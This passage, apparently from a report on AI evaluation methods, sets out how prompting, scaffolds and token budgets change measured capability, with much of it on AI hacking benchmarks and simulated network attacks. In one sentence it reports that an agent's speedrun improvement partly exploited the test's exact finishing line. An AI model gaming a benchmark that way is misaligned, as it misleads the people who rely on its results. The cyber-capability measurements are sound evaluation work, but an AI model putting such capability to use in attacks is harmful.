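Another approach is to measure elicitation by how much it improves performance. A ten-point gain on one benchmark may mean much more than a ten-point gain on another, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques tested on unrelated benchmarks by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it.

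The calculation starts with a model trained on an amount of compute *C*. The evaluator measures its score without the technique and then with it. The next step is to estimate *C′*, the training compute at which a model of the same family would reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C.

For example, GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS, which explores many possible sequences of actions and scores them, beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from the scaffold was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

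Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on school mathematics. The one-off training cost was typically under 1% of the cost of training the original model. This made the survey relevant to policy, because people who could never afford to train a frontier model could still improve one. But some techniques greatly increased inference compute, LATS by a factor of about 80 and the pick-the-best method by about 200. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate the cost of human labour, so their figures can't be used to work out how much a week of engineering would improve a model.

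The estimates were rough because they relied on other researchers' published results, and some of the models compared differed in more than training compute. The estimated gain also grows without limit as the benefit of extra training compute on a benchmark approaches zero. One combination of fine-tuning and majority voting had an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high.

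Epoch AI used the same measure in August 2025 to estimate the gain from training models to reason, and got a value of roughly 10 for the early reasoning models. It reported several difficulties that make the method hard to apply today. Several model families had no compute figures, or too few models to fit a curve. It was unclear which older model a reasoning model should be compared with. Reasoning models also think for longer, so the estimate mixed the effects of better training and more inference compute.

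Training compute has also become a worse yardstick since then. Epoch AI has pointed out that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so we can no longer assume that a newer flagship model had a bigger training run. The benefit of an agent scaffold may have no equivalent in training compute, because a model that can't run commands can't break into a server however much compute went into training it. The 2023 figures are good evidence that techniques that needed little compute once made a large difference, but the hacking evaluator can't take a number from them to use in 2026.

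### Relating score to spending

METR set out more practical measures in July 2026. They use the function *s(x)* introduced earlier, the score that a model reaches at expenditure *x*:

- Score at fixed expenditure: s(x̄), where x̄ is a chosen budget.
- Expenditure at fixed score: s⁻¹(s̄), the smallest budget at which the model reaches a target score s̄.
- Elasticity: ε = Δ ln s / Δ ln x, which is roughly the percentage rise in score for each 1% rise in spending.

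In the earlier illustration, the model scored 42% at $20 per task and 46% at $200. The score at a fixed $200 per task is therefore 46%, and the elasticity is ln(46/42) / ln(10), or about 0.04. The spending needed to reach the 50% threshold is outside the tested range, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The earlier straight-line projection gives $2,000 per task, while a constant elasticity gives about $1,650.

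Each measure suits a different decision. An evaluator matching a known actor's effort needs the score at that actor's budget. An evaluator worried about a threshold needs the spending required to reach it, which has no finite value if the model never does. Elasticity shows whether more spending still raises the score, but it is easy to misread for weak models. A rise from 4% to 8% over a tenfold increase in spending has an elasticity of 0.30, even though the gain is only four percentage points. Reporting both scores alongside the elasticity prevents this misreading.

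The curve can change depending on how an evaluator obtains it. The evaluator can record the score at intermediate points in one long run, or start separate runs with different budgets. METR points out that these methods agree only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects to have. A person would plan differently with a week than with a day, and METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget too, though the size of the effect is unclear. A fixed budget for each task also gives a different curve from a shared budget that the evaluator directs towards the harder tasks.

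### METR's expenditure horizon

METR's *expenditure horizon* compares an agent's curve with a human one. It is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people given the same money:

sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) },

where s_A is the agent's score and s_H the human score. The measure assumes that agents are better value at small budgets and people at large ones, which METR considers a good description of current agents. If agents were better at every budget, the horizon would have no finite value.

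METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR built the human curve from the interviews and the AI estimates described above, scaled up to correct for the missing hours. Both gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and up to five days to speed up a version from March 2026 that already trained in about 86 seconds.

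GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%. The project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of that improvement, because some of the rest exploited the test's exact finishing line. For comparison, METR put the total human effort on the project at about $250,000.

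The dollar values depend heavily on the price assigned to human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, which is more than METR spent on any run. The accounting includes GPU time for the agents but not for the people, though this probably matters little. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across 25 records between them. That is about $300 per record, compared with around $3,600 of labour for a typical record.

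These results are already dated. The Decoder noted that METR's runs did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and the leading models of late 2026 are even newer.

METR lists elicitation among the kinds of AI research where it expects results to take little effort to check, so an evaluator could plot the gain per dollar of scaffold work from a coding agent against the gain from an engineer. If elicitation resembles the speedrun, the first few thousand dollars should go to agents and the rest to people. Running the same agent twice wouldn't necessarily double the gain, because it may only be able to find certain kinds of improvement. It is still unclear whether elicitation resembles the speedrun, since METR tested only one problem, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

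### What evaluators disclose

Few evaluators report how long they spent on elicitation. Kwa and colleagues are an exception, reporting two to three engineer-weeks of iterative development for each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the paper's rate of $143.61 an hour for a human expert, that work would cost between $11,500 and $17,200 per model. The other models got the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. Without this disclosure, readers could not have known from the scores that some models had much more help than others.

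Published costs mostly cover running the tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects figures from several large agent evaluations, which include computing and, where it applies, grading:

| Evaluation | Cost | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | One agent through the task set |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | 75 competitions, with 24 hours on a GPU for each |
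| PaperBench, replicating research papers | About $9,500 | 20 papers, including $1,320 for an AI grader |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks |

The leaderboard's single pass cost $40,000 across 81 combinations of model and benchmark, or about $500 per combination and less than $2 per attempt. A large total therefore doesn't necessarily mean much effort on any one model. Eight passes, for a more reliable result, would cost about $320,000.

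Academic papers often omit far more basic facts. *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4% of the full papers it audited gave the date of the evaluation. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting such settings. Starace's study shows that even one independent researcher can report more fully. It records tool calls, tokens, time and cost for every attempt, and reports that reasoning was off and that 348 of the 6,255 planned runs never finished.

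### A reporting template

The template below lists physical quantities alongside dollar costs so that later readers can apply new prices. Its entries are for the hypothetical two weeks of work on the hacking test. If a system card has room for only a few rows, the most useful are labour, test runs and the latest gains, because they show how hard the evaluator tried and whether further effort was still improving results.

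| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, reasoning setting, whether it refuses; dates of the test |
| Effort to match | Criminal group: 13 person-weeks, $2,000 per target |
| Labour | 80 hours over 14 days; one engineer with hacking experience |
| AI help with engineering | Which coding agent, what it did and what it cost |
| Starting point | Scaffold built for the previous model; its original cost |
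| Development | 12 revisions on 25 separate tasks; up to 3 billion tokens |
| Test runs | 100 tasks × 5 attempts; submissions allowed and feedback given |
| Tokens | Limit of 10 million per attempt; what the count includes; median used |
| Other computing | GPU-hours and type of chip; grading costs |
| One-off cost | $12,000 labour + $3,000 tokens |
| Cost per attempt | Up to $10, at $1 per million tokens on the test date |
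| Score by expenditure | Scores at 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens, with error bars |
| Latest gains | Change in development score from each of the last three revisions |
| Reason for stopping | Deadline, budget or a condition set in advance; ideas left untried |

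## How scores grow with the compute a model may use

The template's score-by-expenditure row requires scores at several token budgets. An evaluator can get them all with a token-budget sweep, which means doing one set of long runs and recording how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded.

### Running a token-budget sweep

The evaluator sets a cap well above the budget that people normally use for the test. The model then attempts every task several times, because it may solve a task on one run and fail on the next. For each success, the evaluator notes how many tokens the model had used when it first reached a correct answer. Under any smaller budget, that run would have failed. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, run *i* has a final score s_i and first reaches it after κ_i tokens, so its score at a budget of *t* tokens is

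S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging S_i(t) over all the runs gives the capability curve.

Suppose a model attempts one hacking task five times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt. It succeeds after 0.8 million, 3 million and 7 million tokens on three attempts and fails on the other two. Its success rate is then 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. Measuring the success rate at every budget up to the cap takes no more compute than measuring it at the cap alone, because the same five attempts provide all the data.

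A curve built this way can never fall, because a run that has succeeded counts as a success at every larger budget. In real use, a model may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Like pass@k, the cumulative curve overstates how well a model performs for a user who can't check its answers.

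### What larger budgets added on five benchmarks

The main experiment in the McFadyen paper covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold and the same prompts. Each model made five runs per task with feedback and five without.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. To save tokens, the researchers ended a run if another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

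The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the cap. The figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
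| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains have spreads almost as large as the gains, so an average of 12 points is a poor prediction for any one model. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because the sweep used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to fewer than one and a half additional problems solved.

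The raw gains are also hard to compare because the budgets grew by different amounts. HealthBench's budget grew by a factor of 625, while TerminalBench's grew by only 37% from the top of its usual range. Ranked by gain per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench moves from near the bottom of the list to second place, and HealthBench stays last. On HealthBench, the usual 16,000 tokens were already enough for this scaffold to score nearly as high as it could.

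The "usual" budgets are partly estimates. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 earlier reports, and 42 of them gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits each task by time instead, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. The researchers converted the longest limit to about 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from that budget.

In its summary of the research, AISI, where most of the paper's researchers work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper gives gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. These figures are consistent because AISI started near the bottom of the usual range and the paper started at the top, after most of the improvement had happened.

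AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The models averaged about 66% on the two benchmarks at the caps. A relative gain of 25% would mean they started from about 53%, and a gain of 25 points would mean they started from about 41%. Either is compatible with the paper's small figures.

For TerminalBench, AISI's starting point is probably closer to ordinary practice. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks get far less than the 3.3 hours behind the 7.3-million-token figure. An evaluator who cites the 1.3 points as evidence that TerminalBench scores have little room to rise is assuming a far more generous test than most published ones.

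### The slope at the cap

A sweep also shows whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2).

Here *y* is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, the slope is

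g = (62 − 60) / 0.301 ≈ 6.6 points per tenfold increase.

The paper calls a curve's remaining growth weak if its slope is below 1, and this curve's slope is still well above that. If the slope stayed the same, the score would reach nearly 69% at 100 million tokens.

A slope of 1 is a low threshold, equivalent to a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget. On a test with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed it. The measure is therefore good at detecting any remaining growth, but "still rising" can mean only that the model solved one more task in two of its five runs.

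Chance also affects the slope. If the two-point gain in the worked example came from 10 late successes in 500 runs, the slope would have a standard error of about 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The error would be larger if the late successes were concentrated on a few tasks, as they probably would be. An evaluator who reports the slope should also report the number of late successes.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving without feedback, but Opus 4 also kept improving when it got feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

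These results come from one scaffold, and a curve can be flat because of the test setup as well as the model. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so they treat the scores as a conservative lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve.

### What large budgets revealed on hacking tasks

The paper also reused two sets of AISI's cybersecurity results, which are the closest evidence to the situation of the evaluator with the 42% score. One set covers ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models' scores were still rising at the cap.

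AISI first reported the effect in March 2026, after running large-budget tests with Irregular, a security company. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

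The gains were roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes more tokens than the last. If each doubling added three points to the hacking evaluator's 42%, three doublings, or eight times the tokens, would bring the score to 51% and put the model over the threshold. Another nine points would take 64 times the original budget. The pattern must eventually end, since no score can exceed 100%.

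Individual runs were still fairly cheap. With the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 for the average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five runs of each of the evaluator's 100 tasks would cost $5,000. Even at the maximum price, five runs would cost less than $300 per task, while the criminal group in the earlier example could spend $2,000 per target. A sweep that is expensive by the standards of ordinary benchmarks may therefore still cost much less per task than a plausible attacker could spend on a target.

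To choose a budget, AISI and Irregular suggest looking at cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The following figures, invented for illustration, are for 100 attempts at hard tasks:

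| Budget per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $200 | 2 | $100 |
| 10 million tokens | $900 | 20 | $45 |
| 50 million tokens | $4,000 | 30 | $133 |

Cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, but an evaluator who stopped there would report 20% for a model that can reach 30%. The last ten successes cost $310 each, which a criminal might willingly pay for access to a company's network. Cost per success is useful for estimating whether an attack is economical, but using it to decide when to stop testing could miss the capabilities that matter most.

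AISI notes that its sample was large enough to show that scores rise with budget but too small to estimate each success rate precisely. AISI also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

### The Last Ones

The second set of results comes from The Last Ones, the simulated network attack introduced earlier. AISI calls such simulations cyber ranges. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular described this one in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (2026). The agent must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software, before it can take data from a protected database. AISI gave the agent standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per run.

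Counting the steps a model completes on the range gives more information than recording only pass or fail. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, but it would have scored the same as a model that failed at the first step if AISI had recorded only completed attacks.

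AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that its scores levelled off within the same limit, but they used a newer checkpoint that does much better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed all 32 steps of the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A model that often finishes the attack has less room to improve, so its scores may have levelled off partly because it is stronger.

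Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also flattened, but at a low level, and McFadyen and colleagues think the model had reached the limit of its ability. The weakest and strongest models therefore had similar slopes. Evaluators should report the score alongside the slope, because the slope alone can't distinguish a model that can't improve further from one that has nearly completed the task.

Some of these curves are based on few runs. In the April results, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five that continued to 100 million. A curve may therefore have the least data at its right-hand end, where an evaluator looks for signs of levelling off.

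### How the budget changes a time horizon

Token budgets also affect time horizons, which AISI calculates for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

In July 2026, AISI reported that the best models went from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a sevenfold increase for 20 times the tokens. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours between the same two budgets.

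The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 4-hour one. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so an estimate of 14 hours requires extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks AISI tested. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every run even with 2.5 million tokens. In May, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The July estimates are good evidence that small budgets shorten the measured horizon, but the exact length for the strongest models depends largely on the fitted curve.

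AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. If those estimates are wrong, the horizons will be wrong at every budget. The comparison between budgets is more reliable, because both horizons use the same task lengths.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the year before July 2026, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated from results at the smaller budget that horizons double every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, though this figure is only illustrative because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

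AISI has good reason to keep the small budget, because it needs to test every model under the same conditions to track progress over time. But a score that is useful for comparing this model with last year's may be far too low for a developer to rely on when deciding on safeguards.

### Why newer models gain more from extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues separate progress between generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model can solve on at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. *Reliability* is how often it solves those tasks. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

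How much a larger budget raises a model's score depends on how many tasks need that budget, whether the model can solve them, and how reliably it does so. In a hypothetical set of 100 hacking tasks, ten take at least 20 million tokens to solve. An older model can't solve those ten at any budget, so raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens doesn't improve its score on them. A newer model can solve them, and the higher cap adds four points to its score if it succeeds on 40% of its runs, or nine points if it succeeds on 90%. Under the lower cap, both models would score zero on these tasks, and the evaluator would miss the difference between them.

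Greater efficiency, by contrast, reduces headroom. If a still newer model could solve the same ten tasks with 2 million tokens each, it would already succeed under the smaller cap, and a larger budget would not raise its score on them. So greater reach and reliability make a curve rise further at large budgets, while greater efficiency moves the rise to smaller budgets.

The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty. The token savings are converted from the paper's logarithmic figures.

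| Benchmark | Change in reach | Change in reliability | Change in tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
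| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six, and on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench the improvement was concentrated on the harder tasks. These tasks generally need the most tokens, so a fixed token cap is most likely to hide a new model's improvements.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That is fair across the benchmarks as a whole, but the efficiency gain on hacking is too large to ignore. Each model's efficiency figure covers only the tasks it can solve, and newer models solve harder ones, which could hide some of the gain. On the 27 hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. A criminal group with a fixed budget would benefit from this efficiency as well as from the wider reach.

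Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones on some benchmarks, but not on all. The researchers also measured how steeply each curve rose once a model had begun to succeed. On the hacking challenges, newer models almost always had steeper curves. On both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did in only 8 of the 15, about what chance would produce. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

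Training may be one cause of the steeper curves. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of compute per task used in their training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the second ability compute extrapolation and considers it a recent development that AI companies are still learning to produce. If this is right, evaluators can't safely cap the test budget at the largest amount of compute per task used in training. Better management of long histories and of teams of agents may further increase how much compute a model can usefully spend.

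### Whether the growth continues

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds by contrast that scores rise more and more slowly with inference compute and eventually plateau in every release period it covers. It also finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any given amount of inference compute, and that a model needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

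These plateaus are compatible with McFadyen and colleagues' rising curves if each generation of models levels off at a larger budget than the last. Larger models in the MIRI analysis also gained more per token on long, hard tasks. Evaluators therefore have little assurance that a budget large enough for last year's model is large enough for this year's.

Whether a curve looks flat also depends on how it is plotted. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents assigned to improve other AI models through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the first half added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8.

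The paper describes these gains as front-loaded, which is true when they are plotted against tokens on a linear axis. But McFadyen and colleagues' formula gives slopes of about 7 points per tenfold increase for GSM8K and 33 for HumanEval, both far above their threshold of 1. Buying another million tokens would therefore look like poor value, but scores are still rising enough to matter to someone worried about an attacker with ten times the budget.

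The same study found a clear ceiling on scores for harder tasks. Extra tokens helped the agents refine their initial strategy but didn't lead them to a better one. This differs from AISI's hacking results, where some of the hardest tasks were solvable only with large budgets. More compute seems to help much with a hard task only when the model can come up with a workable approach.

Some evaluators now allow budgets far larger than those in the McFadyen sweep. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. The leaderboard allows each attempt 10 billion tokens, 200 times the cap on AISI's hacking challenges, and seven days. One earlier run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to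 17 weeks. The original programs are public, so memorisation may have helped, although models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

A benchmark can become misleading as models improve, even if its rules stay the same. On PaperBench, people scored about twice as high as the best AI agent but had four times as long, as joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. The agents' shorter limit may have been reasonable in April 2025, when they stopped improving after a few hours, but joelbkr expects that models from a year later could have made good use of much more time.

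The models in the 2026 sweeps are no longer the strongest, and the tests that produced the clearest curves are becoming too easy. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded on every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Once a model solves a range every time, a larger budget can't raise its score, and the evaluator needs a harder test to measure the effect of extra tokens.

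## How scores grow with engineering work on prompts and scaffolds

Evaluators have often plotted score against tokens, but almost never against engineer-hours. One set of long runs gives a whole token curve. The effect of engineer-hours is harder to measure, because an engineer who has spent a week on a scaffold (many papers call it a harness) can't go back and spend the same week differently, and a second engineer would have other ideas. Most of the evidence therefore comes from before-and-after comparisons, in which evaluators test a model, change or replace its scaffold, and test the model again.

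Gains vary widely across these comparisons. Scaffold work added 8 percentage points in one study and more than 60 in another. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers ran the comparisons.

### What a fair comparison needs

Under AISI's protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot, keep test data out of development, and report both positive and negative results.

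For the hacking evaluator, the baseline is the scaffold that scored 42%. The new scaffold should get the same model version, token budget and number of attempts. If it also generates eight possible actions at every step, any gain will reflect both better design and more compute. A gain can also come from tuning that other people have already done. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares automatic methods for improving scaffolds. To avoid this problem, it starts every method from the same minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool, and switches off a component that fetches scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark.

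The pilot covers only a few tasks and is meant to catch major faults, such as a scoring script that rejects correct answers because of a stray space. Choosing the analysis in advance keeps the evaluator from trying several and reporting the one that gives the best result. Reporting negative results keeps colleagues from repeating a failed idea. It also lets readers see how many scaffolds the evaluator tried before finding the best one, which affects how far they should trust its score.

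*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets of items: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% held out for the final measurement. The network, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, counts tuning on the same data used to report results among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb and leaves much of the detail on agents to other documents.

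The rule works badly for a small test. If the hacking evaluator kept only 25 of the 100 tasks for measurement, the score would have a standard error of about 10 points, and a real gain of 8 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Tuning on tasks outside the test, as suggested earlier, leaves all 100 for measurement.

### Two early studies with very different results

In March 2024, METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, ranging from repairing servers to answering research questions, and used none of them to develop its agents. It then ran GPT-4 on them with increasingly complex scaffolds. The simplest let the model run only Bash and Python commands. The most complex added browsing and file editing, and generated eight possible actions at every step, from which a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

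OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% with the simplest scaffold. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR's scaffold improvements, which roughly reflected a year of its work, then raised the score from 30% to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

Each of those two scores had a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that scaffold work adds little. It is much better evidence that the developer's training adds a lot, though the measured gain from training may be somewhat too large because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model.

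Nine months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported far larger gains on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises for high-school students. GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 in the original benchmark paper. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer existed. With the original agent design and one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85, or about 30%. After some weeks of changes, and with five attempts per task, it solved 79, which the paper reports as 92%. The paper's headline figure of 95% came from an agent that used a stronger model, o1-preview, to write the plans.

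The changes were all simple. The agent could now see its whole history instead of its last five steps, and 3,500 characters of each output instead of 500. It also got 30 turns instead of 10, missing software packages that the model had tried to use, and a step for reasoning before acting. A more elaborate design that explored several branches in parallel did no better.

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from their starting points. The original InterCode agent was badly limited, and it seems to have suited GPT-4o especially poorly, since the older GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks with it. Turtayev and colleagues' finished agent solved eight fewer tasks without the setting that forces output into a fixed format. METR's simplest scaffold already handled long outputs and slow commands properly, and it did noticeably better than two public scaffolds that METR tried, so METR's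 30% reflected some of the fixes that count as gains in the other study.

The studies also counted attempts differently. Allowing ten attempts with the original InterCode agent raised the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 26 to 43. Retries could therefore account for up to 17 of the 53 extra tasks that the final agent solved, leaving at least 36 for the design changes. METR's tasks didn't allow repeated submissions.

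Turtayev and colleagues reported results on the same tasks they used to develop their agent. Those tasks were all hacking exercises, so installing one cryptography tool could help with many of them. METR's 12 task families had much less in common. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the answers in training. An agent told to guess the answers without solving the tasks got nine right.

The 92% is still useful evidence that models of the time were better at hacking than some earlier testers had concluded. Those testers had reported low scores on the same exercises, and a few weeks of ordinary repairs were enough to raise them. Google's Project Naptime had already shown a similar effect, with better agent design raising the score on one set of Meta's security tests from 5% to 100%. But an evaluator whose scaffold already works shouldn't expect a gain of 60 percentage points.

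### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

AI companies have since put far more engineering into scaffolds than any evaluator has. If that work raised scores generally, time horizons measured with plain scaffolds would be too low. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing the two scaffolds it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe, with commercial products. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model advise, propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

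METR used a bootstrap to judge the differences. It resampled the results at random many times, recalculated both time horizons for each sample, and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly ahead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looks better if anything, but the difference is not statistically significant.

METR also checked whether the comparison was unfair to the products. Where the products did much worse than the plain scaffolds, it read the transcripts, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers containing spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. The products might also have needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million per attempt, and its curve with Claude Code hadn't clearly flattened by then. METR ran it again with 32 million, and in a preliminary measurement the time horizon barely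 changed.

The comparison covers only two models, and finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate one. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could make the products perform moderately better. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, might also do better than plain GPT-5, though METR doubts it would double the time horizon. The products are designed for a person to check in now and then, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help even though no user was there to reply.

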